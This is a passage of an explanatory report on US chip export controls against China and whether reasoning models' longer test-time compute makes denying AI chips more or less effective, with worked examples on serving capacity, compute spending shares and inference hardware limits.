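# Reasoning models, test-time compute and the effect of denying AI chips

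## Chip export controls, reasoning models and the cost of answering a query

Compute denial is the attempt to limit a country's AI by restricting its access to advanced chips, chip memory and chipmaking tools. The United States has pursued it against China since October 2022. Compute means the computing work that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it, and AI companies use it for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a long run on large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

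In September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, showed o1, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model called R1 four months later. Each answer from such a model takes more chip time, and analysts disagree about how this affects a country short of chips. Some conclude that being denied chips now hurts the country more, because it can serve fewer people or must let its models reason less. Others reply that chip controls restrict running models less than training them, or that more efficient methods cancel the extra demand.

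### US controls on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad package of chip export controls on 7 October 2022. It added advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to the US list of controlled goods, and required licences for items going to Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited concerns about weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. Later that month, BIS explained that the United States would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" over its competitors in advanced logic and memory chips.

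The 2022 rule judged chips on processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They also expected Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to need years to produce anything better that complied. Instead, Nvidia modified its existing A100. Its chips contain electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to isolate defects, and it blew fuses on the A100 to slow the interconnect without reducing processing power. It sold the result in China as the A800, followed by the H800, a lightly re-engineered version of its next chip, the H100. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood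 the problem by December 2022, but the sales stayed legal until October 2023. Over the preceding twelve months, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China, a figure that includes some chips of little use for AI.

In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect speed as a test and judged chips by total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on, and performance density divides that total by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, described one of the new tiers as a total of 2,400 to 4,800 combined with a density of 1.6 to 5.92. Slowing a chip's interconnect no longer exempted it, so the A800 and H800 fell under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory that suits it to inference.

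On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, whose speed often limits how quickly a model produces text. Chinese chip designers relied on foreign HBM for their own processors, and the new rule required a licence to send it to China. The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when the Trump administration told Nvidia that the chip also needed a licence. The administration reversed this decision that summer and began issuing H20 licences in August, on terms that required Nvidia to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

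The United States made a larger reversal on the H200, a stronger chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* listed conditions including a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers, independent testing in the United States and a 25 per cent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

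From December 2025 through May 2026, the US administration approved nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese companies, according to a congressional disclosure reported by The Straits Times in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Part of the reason was that Beijing restricts H200 imports to steer its companies towards Chinese processors. It allowed the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, but required each company to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Reuters later reported that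 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention selling such an entity computing time. Demand for chips then rose in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries, where data centres sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 BIS restricted the practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a threshold that The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote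 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains in detail. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. BIS maintains that such rentals had been unlawful since 2023. The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that BIS never enforced.

One day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that the company gave no reason. As of early December 2026, US policy still allows H200 and H20 sales to vetted Chinese buyers and bars the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations, but Nvidia is not shipping the chips it may sell. Congress may soon write tighter limits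 into law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require a tracking or monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.

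### How a reasoning model learns and how it answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so a 500-token answer takes 500 steps. Before o1, chatbots often gave an answer to a hard mathematics problem within a few lines, which left little room to find errors.

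OpenAI published few technical details of o1, so outsiders had to infer its method. DeepSeek published a detailed paper on R1. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, concluded that the basic recipe was fairly simple. Developers start with an ordinary language model and give it difficult problems in mathematics, science and coding with checkable results. The model writes out attempts, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, adjusts its weights to make text like that which led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps, because the reward depends on the final result. Over many rounds, the model learns to write longer attempts in which it rechecks earlier steps, abandons failing approaches and tries others. Ball quotes DeepSeek's researchers as reporting that they had not programmed these behaviours, which emerged as test-time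 computation increased.

When a user asks a question, a reasoning model first writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, and then an answer that draws on it. The trace is often many times longer than the answer. Users of R1 could read the full trace, while OpenAI showed users of o1 only a summary. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses on one query or task. Longer traces increase it, as does running the model several times on the same problem and keeping the best attempt.

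In September 2024, many observers assumed that OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. R1 appeared on 20 January 2025 and matched or nearly matched o1 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (a mathematics competition) and Codeforces (a programming competition). DeepSeek let anyone download the weights, and Ball put the cost of using R1's largest version at one twenty-seventh of o1's. On 27 January Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent, and commentators asked whether the export controls had failed and whether large amounts of compute still mattered.

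The 2022 loophole accounts for some of DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek reported training V3, the language model underneath R1, with 2,788,000 hours of H800 time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That excludes spending on chip purchases, the data centre and staff. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy that relied on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, including 30,000 H20s, as CSIS noted. If that is right, the company had far more hardware than the training figure suggests.

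### What a longer answer costs

The chips run the model once for each new token, which requires reading its weights from memory. If the weights in use take up W bytes and the memory delivers B bytes a second, each step takes at least W/B seconds, and an answer of N tokens takes at least N × W/B. For a model of 70 billion weights at one byte each, running on a single H200 whose memory delivers about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, each step takes at least about 15 thousandths of a second. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens takes a little over 7 seconds, and one of 5,000 tokens takes about 73.

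In practice, operators run many queries together, so reading the weights once serves perhaps 50 users. Batching greatly reduces the chip time per query for short and long answers alike. The long answer occupies its place in the batch for ten times as many steps, so it still takes about ten times as much chip time as the short one.

The multiple is only approximately ten because some costs do not grow in proportion to the length of the answer. The chips process the user's question once, however long the answer, so when the question is a long document and the reply is brief, writing ten times as much raises the cost less than tenfold. But the chips also keep a working record of every token so far in the same fast memory and read it at every step, so a long trace takes up room that other users' queries could have used. Where memory is the bottleneck, the operator has to run fewer queries at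 a time, and the cost per query can rise more than tenfold.

Serving capacity is the number of tokens per day that a country's or company's chips can produce for users at acceptable speed. The definition includes speed because an operator can usually get more tokens out of a chip by enlarging the batch, which makes each user wait longer. Suppose a company can produce a trillion tokens a day. At 500 tokens a query it can answer two billion queries, and at 5,000 it can answer 200 million. If its users send 100 million queries a day, it can answer them all at the longer length. If they send a billion, it must refuse most of them, shorten the reasoning, switch to a smaller model or find more chips.

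Delivered capability is what users actually get: how well the model performs at the reasoning length its operator allows, times the number of tasks served. Write p(L) for the share of tasks the model solves with L tokens each, C for serving capacity and M for the number of tasks users bring. Then

delivered capability = p(L) × min(M, C/L)

As an invented example, suppose a company can serve a trillion tokens a day and demand exceeds that. If using 500 tokens per task solves half of routine tasks and using 5,000 solves 80 per cent, the short setting solves a billion tasks a day and the long one 160 million. On hard tasks, if the short setting solves 1 per cent and the long one 40 per cent, they solve 20 million and 80 million a day. An operator short of chips therefore solves more tasks with longer reasoning only where the success rate rises by a larger factor than the token count.

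According to the formula, losing some of the spare chips does not affect users while capacity exceeds demand. Once demand exceeds capacity, losing half the chips halves delivered capability at any given reasoning length. If longer reasoning uses ten times as many tokens per query, the shortage begins at a tenth as many queries.

BIS first defended the controls mainly as a limit on training. In October 2023 it said the tighter thresholds were needed to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Longer answers drew attention to running models because they reduced the number of users a given stock of chips could serve. The bureau's November 2026 rule on rented computing refers to both training and running advanced models.

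## The case that longer reasoning makes chip denial bite harder

In December 2024, three months after OpenAI showed o1, Lennart Heim discussed chip controls with Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk. Heim, an information scientist at the American research organisation RAND, said that longer replies occupy chips that other users need. In the published conversation, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Schneider concluded that if models think for three minutes, or ten, or an hour, a nation needs far more compute to get the same economic or military benefit, so "inference scaling makes the case for export controls even stronger".

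Heim was more guarded about timing. Training a competitive model then took around 20,000 chips, and he thought a Chinese developer could still find that many. He was less sure that Chinese companies had enough compute to deploy a model once large numbers of people began using it. He gave the example of a company that, for lack of compute, can support 1 million users instead of 10 million. Such a company also collects less data and revenue, so it has less to spend on chips for its next model.

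Heim returned to the argument in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, in an essay with Sihao Huang. They argued that export controls have trouble stopping any single training run but more easily affect a whole ecosystem, mainly by limiting how many people its companies can serve. They added that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 per cent of their compute running finished models, and did so even before reasoning models. The effect would also depend on the use. A state that wants AI for mass surveillance has to run it at enormous scale and would feel a shortage, while a single user with a demanding task would hardly notice one.

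The following month, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Heim and Ashley Lin, also of RAND, urged Washington to restrict chips with fast memory such as the H20, because performance now improved with the compute used in deployment as well as in training. Washington imposed the restriction in April and reversed it that summer.

In the ChinaTalk conversation, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, pointed out a drawback of arguing this way. If controls are meant to prevent the training of a particular dangerous system, officials can name that system, but controls meant to limit how much AI a country can run affect its general productivity and are less closely linked to any specific military use.

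### Ord's calculation, and what stolen weights are worth

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, works out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) how extra inference reduces the number of copies of a model that a developer can run. When training ends, the developer of a leading model can use the training chips to run many copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number at "millions". Suppose the developer instead reaches the same level of ability without further enlarging pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, by letting the model use 100 times more inference on each task. The same chips then run a hundredth as many copies, so on the day of release the model can do 1 per cent as many tasks. Ord notes that one can equally picture the same number of copies working 100 times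 more slowly, since the work done per day is the same.

More recent figures start from a higher number, but the proportional effect is the same. In October 2026, Jason Li estimated in *The finances of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) at the same time. If each task needed 100 times as many tokens, those agents would finish 1 per cent as many tasks a day.

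The fall to 1 per cent as many tasks is probably the largest loss to expect. Ord compares a model that reasons at length with one that reached the same ability through pre-training, and the second would probably be bigger. *Scaling inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that models relying on long reasoning will have significantly fewer weights than equally capable models that do not. If the bigger model had ten times as many weights in use, each of its tokens would take about ten times as long, and switching to long reasoning would leave about 10 per cent as many tasks instead of 1 per cent.

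Ord points out that anyone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. If training compute levelled off and inference per task grew a hundredfold, running the model would account for most of the cost of using it at scale, so stolen weights would be worth less. Openly released weights would also be worth less to the people who download them, and would be less worrying as a way for capability to spread. *Scaling inference* applies this to states, arguing that even if a government stole a frontier model, a rival with more chips and electricity to run it might still come out ahead. This helps the case for compute denial, because it means that a leak of American models, or DeepSeek's habit of publishing its own, does not make chips irrelevant.

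Ord makes an exception for people who want only a few answers for their own use. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon could let a weaker model reason for a very long time, so more models would reach the dangerous level. *Scaling inference* rates this risk lower and predicts that terrorist groups will lack the money and hardware to get much output from a stolen model. Which view is right depends on how much output an attack would take.

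Ord was writing about AI governance in general, not defending the controls on China. He expects export controls on chips to become "less effective in controlling AI diffusion", because developers can spread inference over many smaller data centres and more companies can supply it. His view is compatible with Heim's because controls can reduce a country's total stock of chips, and so the number of tasks it can serve, without keeping a capability out altogether. That would mean denying the country even a small stock, and inference needs no large central cluster that officials could watch.

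Proponents make three separate claims about how longer reasoning hurts a country with fewer chips. The threshold claim is that capacity that was ample for short answers becomes too small for long ones. The quality claim is that the country with more chips can let its models think longer and so gets better answers. The feedback claim is that models also produce training data and do research as they run, so a country that runs fewer of them builds a worse next model.

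### Threshold: capacity that was ample becomes short

The threshold version of the argument follows from the formula for delivered capability, in which the number of tasks served is either capacity divided by tokens per task or demand, whichever is smaller. In an invented example, Country A can produce 10 trillion tokens a day, and Country B, which cannot buy advanced chips, can produce 1 trillion. Both run the same model, and users in each country want 500 million tasks a day.

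| Tokens per task | Tasks A serves per day | Tasks B serves per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 million (100%) | 500 million (100%) | 1:1 |
| 10,000 | 500 million (100%) | 100 million (20%) | 5:1 |
| 100,000 | 100 million (20%) | 10 million (2%) | 10:1 |

At 1,000 tokens per task, B's lack of chips does not affect its users. B runs out of capacity at 2,000 tokens per task (1 trillion divided by 500 million), and A runs out at 20,000. Between those lengths, the ratio of tasks A can complete to tasks B can complete grows in proportion to the tokens used per task. Past 20,000 tokens, both countries are short of capacity and longer reasoning cuts their output by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 10:1, the ratio of their capacities.

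The absolute gap, however, grows and then shrinks as tasks take more tokens. A serves 400 million more tasks than B at 10,000 tokens per task, and the gap peaks at 450 million at 20,000 tokens. By 100,000 tokens it falls to 90 million, because A can no longer serve most of its own users either. Denial therefore deprives B's users of the most tasks when answers are long enough to exceed B's chip capacity but short enough for A to keep serving its users.

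None of this happens unless B's demand exceeds its capacity, and in December 2024 nobody on the podcast could show that China's demand did. Miller had seen reports that renting AI chips cost less in China than in the United States, which suggested either that chips were not scarce there or that few customers wanted them. He also noted that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not raised their spending on data centres as Google and Microsoft had. Heim agreed that there was no solid evidence yet that China could barely meet its own demand. By 2026 supporters of the argument could cite some cases. For example, Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, limited new subscriptions to its coding service when its servers could not keep up.

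How much demand to count is also debatable. A 2026 essay from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis argues that the contest with the United States is over "serving [the model] to the planet". It says Chinese companies need large amounts of decent compute, but not the best chips, to keep their services fast and cheap as they expand into the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Latin America. In the invented example, if B also wanted to serve 500 million tasks a day for foreign users, its capacity would run out at 1,000 tokens per task instead of 2,000.

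The threshold version also depends on long reasoning being common. Ord points out that an operator can fit the length to the task, using perhaps 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. In the example, if a tenth of B's tasks take 10,000 tokens and the rest still take 1,000, the average is 1,900, and B can serve everyone. Capacity runs short only if the average length rises, and the average may rise much less than the length of the longest answers.

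### Quality: more chips buy longer thinking

Country B can still serve all 500 million tasks if it limits each one to 2,000 tokens. Its answers will then be worse than those of A, which allows 20,000. Lin and Heim gave the technical basis for this when they wrote that o1 and R1 had revealed a new scaling law, in which more compute during deployment gives better performance. Ord expects the same inequality among individual users. When most of the gain came from pre-training, everyone had much the same model, but OpenAI now charges ten times more for access to the version that uses the most inference.

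The size of the gap depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model succeeds on 70 per cent of routine tasks with 2,000 tokens and 85 per cent with 20,000. B, using the smaller budget, solves 350 million tasks a day and A solves 425 million, so ten times as many chips let A solve about a fifth more. On hard problems the success rates might be 2 per cent and 30 per cent, and A would then solve 150 million a day to B's 10 million, or 15 times as many.

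That ratio is larger than the ratio of the chips only because B chose a poor reasoning length. B could use 20,000 tokens per task as A does, serve 50 million tasks instead of 500 million, and solve 15 million of them. Whatever length A picks, B can pick it too and serve at least a tenth as many tasks. So if both have the same model and the same demand, and B chooses its length sensibly, A's lead in solved tasks cannot exceed 10:1 in either the quality version or the threshold version.

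The quality version of the argument assumes that answers keep improving over the range of lengths that A has enough chips to run and B does not. If they stop improving at 2,000 tokens, A's extra chips don't make its answers better. Ord reports that gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that they are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on work that takes people a long time.

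The quality version also assumes that there are many tasks. A poorer country can concentrate its tokens on a few problems. B could set aside a tenth of its daily capacity, 100 billion tokens, and use 100 million on each of 1,000 priority problems while keeping nine tenths of its service to the public. A weapons laboratory or intelligence agency in B with a short list of hard questions would get answers as good as those its counterpart in A would get. The same reasoning underlies Heim and Huang's contrast between mass surveillance and single users, and it limits what the quality version can claim about military advantage. Chip denial would still hurt uses that need long reasoning on very many tasks, such as analyzing a whole population's communications with a reasoning model.

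More efficient reasoning does not necessarily close the gap. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", where better methods let a small developer reach a given level of ability, from a "performance effect", where a developer with more chips uses the same methods to go further. If a new technique halves the tokens a problem needs, B can serve twice as many tasks, and A can use the compute it saves on harder problems. This argument holds only while there are harder problems worth solving with longer reasoning.

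### Feedback: running models helps to build the next one

In the threshold and quality versions of the argument, the gap between two countries is at most the ratio of their chips. The feedback version removes that limit, because a shortage this year affects the model a country has next year. If A's next model needed half as many tokens per task as B's, a 10:1 advantage in capacity would become a 20:1 advantage in tasks once both countries were short of capacity.

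Heim described several ways this could happen. A company with fewer users earns less revenue and so has fewer chips for its next training cycle. AI models increasingly help engineers with AI research, so a company with ten times the compute of its competitor has, in effect, ten times as many AI "employees". Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data and to grade the output of new models, and Heim expected this to blur the line between training and deployment. He and Huang added that deployment compute helps companies to build and distil better models, where distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

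AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, shows how inference can turn into a stronger model. Ord describes the method in detail:

1. The developers began with a network that knew nothing about Go. Given a position, it suggested moves and estimated who would win.
2. They combined it with a search procedure that called the network thousands of times before each move, in order to look ahead. The combination played better than the network alone and cost far more compute per move.
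3. Two copies of the combination played 25,000 games against each other.
4. The developers trained the network on those games, so that its first guess moved closer to what the search would have chosen and its estimates moved closer to the real results.
5. They repeated the cycle with the improved network.

Within 72 hours of starting training, AlphaGo Zero could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, its Elo rating was 5,185, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. The final network was rated 3,055 without any search, so it had learned from the search to play at a professional level with little computation per move. Almost all of this training consisted of running the network, so a developer with a tenth of the chips would have needed about ten times as long to play the same games.

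It is unknown whether language models can improve in this way. Ord calls it a plausible route to rapid progress, but notes that the gains may level off quickly, each round may take too long, and no laboratory is yet known to have succeeded with it. Go has a definite winner, so the program can learn whether its search was right. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but much other work does not.

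There is better evidence for the weaker claim that training already uses inference. A model uses inference to write out its attempts during reinforcement learning. An Epoch AI analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, found that reasoning models from Nvidia and Microsoft had relied heavily on synthetic data from other AI systems. Research also takes far more compute than the final training run. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12 and 23 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu did not measure how much of it was inference.

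This evidence both supports and weakens the feedback version. If most of the cost of a new model is exploration, a country short of chips can explore less. But a company that follows the leaders can skip much of the exploration by learning which ideas worked, and it can train on text that other companies' models generated. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this by checking whether companies behind the frontier devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fitted the pattern and Z.ai did not, and with three companies and wide margins of error they called the result inconclusive. The feedback version therefore holds only if followers cannot borrow the leaders' data and ideas cheaply enough to make up for the inference they lack.

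It must also assume that money follows users. Heim accepted that Chinese state subsidies could replace some of the missing revenue.

### How much compute goes to serving users

Heim and Huang gave no source for their figure of 60 to 80 per cent, and the argument depends partly on it. Suppose answers become ten times longer, and a company wants to serve the same number without cutting its research. If serving took 70 per cent of its compute, the company now needs 7.3 times as many chips. If serving took 27 per cent, it needs 3.4 times as many. Longer reasoning therefore strains a limited stock of chips more when a larger share of compute goes to users.

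Epoch AI later used press reports of investor documents to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split between the two. Epoch AI has also compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for MiniMax and Z.ai from their Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents. The newest account, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), is based on the company's own filing.

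| Company and period | Share of compute spending on serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about 40% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | about 21% | Epoch AI |
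| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | about 5% | Epoch AI |

None of these figures reaches 60 per cent, but some leave out compute that serves users. Tom's Hardware counts free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, separately, and including it would raise the ceiling for 2026 to about 34 per cent. The OpenAI figures probably omit the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. The high estimate for those chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI divided its own fleet evenly between serving users and other work, adding those chips would bring the 2025 share to 60 per cent, the bottom of Heim and Huang's range. OpenAI's accounts provide a rough check on the even division. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's cost of revenue, most of which is probably inference, was $7.5 billion in 2025, or 46 per cent of the $16.3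 billion that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's cloud spending that year.

The figure could also be right if "deployment" covers every use of a trained model. Its share would then be higher than the table shows, because Anthropic's research spending includes its own staff's use of Claude, and reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation also use inference. The companies' accounts do not separate these uses out. The split inside a few laboratories also does not describe a whole country. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, and its estimates for Google and Meta deliberately exclude systems such as those that choose advertisements, which are also models in constant use. Still, for the companies that build leading models, 60 to 80 per cent looks too high for the share of compute spent on users.

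Anthropic reports in its filing that it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute", yet its serving share fell from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent in a year. A developer that uses most of its chips for other work has a reserve it could move to customers. If Anthropic stopped its research entirely, it could serve nearly four times as many tokens, but it would sacrifice its next model. Z.ai, which devoted about 5 per cent of its compute spending to users in early 2025, had a proportionally larger reserve and still limited sign-ups the following winter.

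A company short of chips can therefore complete fewer tasks, shorten its models' reasoning or do less research, and it has some choice among these. It cannot suffer the full loss in all three at once, since moving a chip from research to customers eases one shortage and worsens the other. Adding up the threshold, quality and feedback effects would therefore count the same missing chips several times. Only lost revenue adds a further loss, because customers whom the company turns away this year would have paid for some of next year's research.

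## The case that chip controls restrict running models less than training them

The argument that longer reasoning strengthens compute denial depends mainly on how many chips a country has. In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay that ChinaTalk published in early 2025, Venkat Somala focused instead on what kind of chips it has. Somala, who had worked for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, agreed with Heim that inference was becoming central to AI progress. But he thought this helped China, because the hardware the controls had left it with was much better suited to running models than to training them.

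Chinese companies could still buy the H20, and Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million of them in 2024, most of which probably went to China. They had also stocked up on A100s, A800s and H800s. Many firms had bought chips in 2023 to build their own models, during a rush known as the Hundred Model War, but had since given up and left the chips underused.

Many of these chips sit in scattered data centres. An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, observed that many of China's advertised clusters of 10,000 chips were collections of unconnected chips in different places. These collections are poorly suited to training a leading model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model requires only enough linked chips to hold one copy of it, so a small data centre can be useful.

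Somala concluded that Washington should tighten the controls, starting with a ban on the H20. He argued that controls take one or two years to have their full effect because companies keep using the chips they already own. He expected a longer delay for inference, since old chips stay useful for it, so he wanted the ban in place before inference became the main use of compute. He also claimed that efficient Chinese software could more than make up for the missing chips, but his argument about hardware does not depend on that.

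### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Chips run a language model in two stages. In prefill they process the user's whole prompt, and in decode they write the answer one token at a time. Both stages use attention, a calculation that relates each token to all the tokens before it. To avoid repeating work, the chips store two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token they have processed. This store, the KV cache, is why long reasoning traces take up so much memory.

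1. In prefill, the chips read the model's weights from memory and apply them to all the prompt's tokens in parallel. They save the keys and values for each token.
2. To write each token of the answer, they read the weights again, along with the entire KV cache for that query. They then do the arithmetic for that one token.
3. They add the new token's keys and values to the cache and repeat the second step until the answer ends.

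In prefill, a chip can read the weights once and do the arithmetic for all the tokens in an 8,000-token prompt, but in decode it must read them again for each token a query generates. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, and memory speed limits decode. Batching lets many queries share each reading of the weights, but each query has its own KV cache, so reading the caches takes longer as the batch grows.

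Somala reports that chips typically use about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training. He adds that chips' arithmetic speed has been growing about threefold every two years, but their memory speed and capacity only about 1.6-fold. If memory is the limit, a new chip's faster arithmetic does little to speed up token generation. He estimates that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the current generation's inference performance.

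### Where the limit changes on a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates both limits for Kimi K2.6, an openly released Chinese model. It has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them to process each token. In the calculation, the model runs on an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips. Together the chips can perform 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read 576 trillion bytes a second from memory. Each query has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

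Epoch assumes that a chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so each stage lasts as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(arithmetic time, memory time)

Write n for the number of queries the rack handles together. In prefill, each prompt token needs two operations per active weight, plus attention operations that grow with the length of the context. The arithmetic time is then

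8,000 × n × (weight operations per token ÷ 4-bit speed + attention operations per token ÷ 8-bit speed)

which comes to about n milliseconds. The weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the rack reads them once in prefill but 1,000 times in decode. Each query's KV cache adds about 0.28 gigabytes to every decode step, so the memory time in decode is

1,000 × (500 GB + 0.28 GB × n) ÷ 576 TB per second

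| Stage | Arithmetic time (ms) | Memory time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0n | 0.9 + 0.0005n |
| Decode | 0.5n | 868 + 0.5n |
| Both | 1.5n | 869 + 0.5n |

Operators can overlap the two stages through chunked prefill, in which the rack uses its spare arithmetic capacity to start on the next users' prompts while memory speed is holding back decode. The total time is then the larger of the two sums in the bottom row, 1.5n and 869 + 0.5n, which are equal when n is 869. Below that, memory is the limit, and each extra query raises the rack's output, from about 109,000 tokens a second at 100 queries to about 667,000 at 869. Above 869, arithmetic is the limit, and extra queries make each user wait longer without raising output.

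With a context of 25,000 tokens, the limiting factor changes at 130 queries instead of 869. Attention relates each token to the tokens before it, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the KV cache grows linearly. This seems to contradict Somala, who wrote that memory limits chips most in long-context work and that old hardware therefore holds up best there.

The contradiction comes largely from an assumption about the prompt. Epoch treats each query as a single exchange, in which the rack processes every prompt token from scratch. But each step of an agent's work adds only a little to a long history that the chips have already processed. SemiAnalysis replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that chips could take more than 95 per cent of the input from the KV cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). In its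 tests with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. At a 95 per cent reuse rate, the chips would process only about 4,400 new input tokens, but they would have to keep all 88,000 in the cache and read them at every step of generating the answer. Somala is right that memory is the main limit on this kind of work, and Epoch also describes long-context requests as more deeply limited by memory.

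Memory also remains the limit over a wider range on real hardware than Epoch's formulas predict. Epoch compared the formulas with 111 test runs and estimated that chips reach about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. At those speeds, the limit for 8,000-token prompts would switch from memory to arithmetic at roughly 4,500 queries rather than 869. Epoch attributes part of the shortfall in memory speed to time spent moving data between chips, which its formulas leave out.

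### What the H20 kept and what it lost

Somala gives the memory figures for the H20 and the H100. The last row uses total processing performance. The H20's is just below 2,400, the level at which the October 2023 rule's controlled tier began.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB per second | 3.4 TB per second |
| Total processing performance | about 2,370 | about 15,800 |

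The H20 has 18 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100 but 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed. According to Somala, the H20 generates up to 20 per cent more tokens a second at its peak and takes 25 per cent less time between tokens, at low batch sizes.

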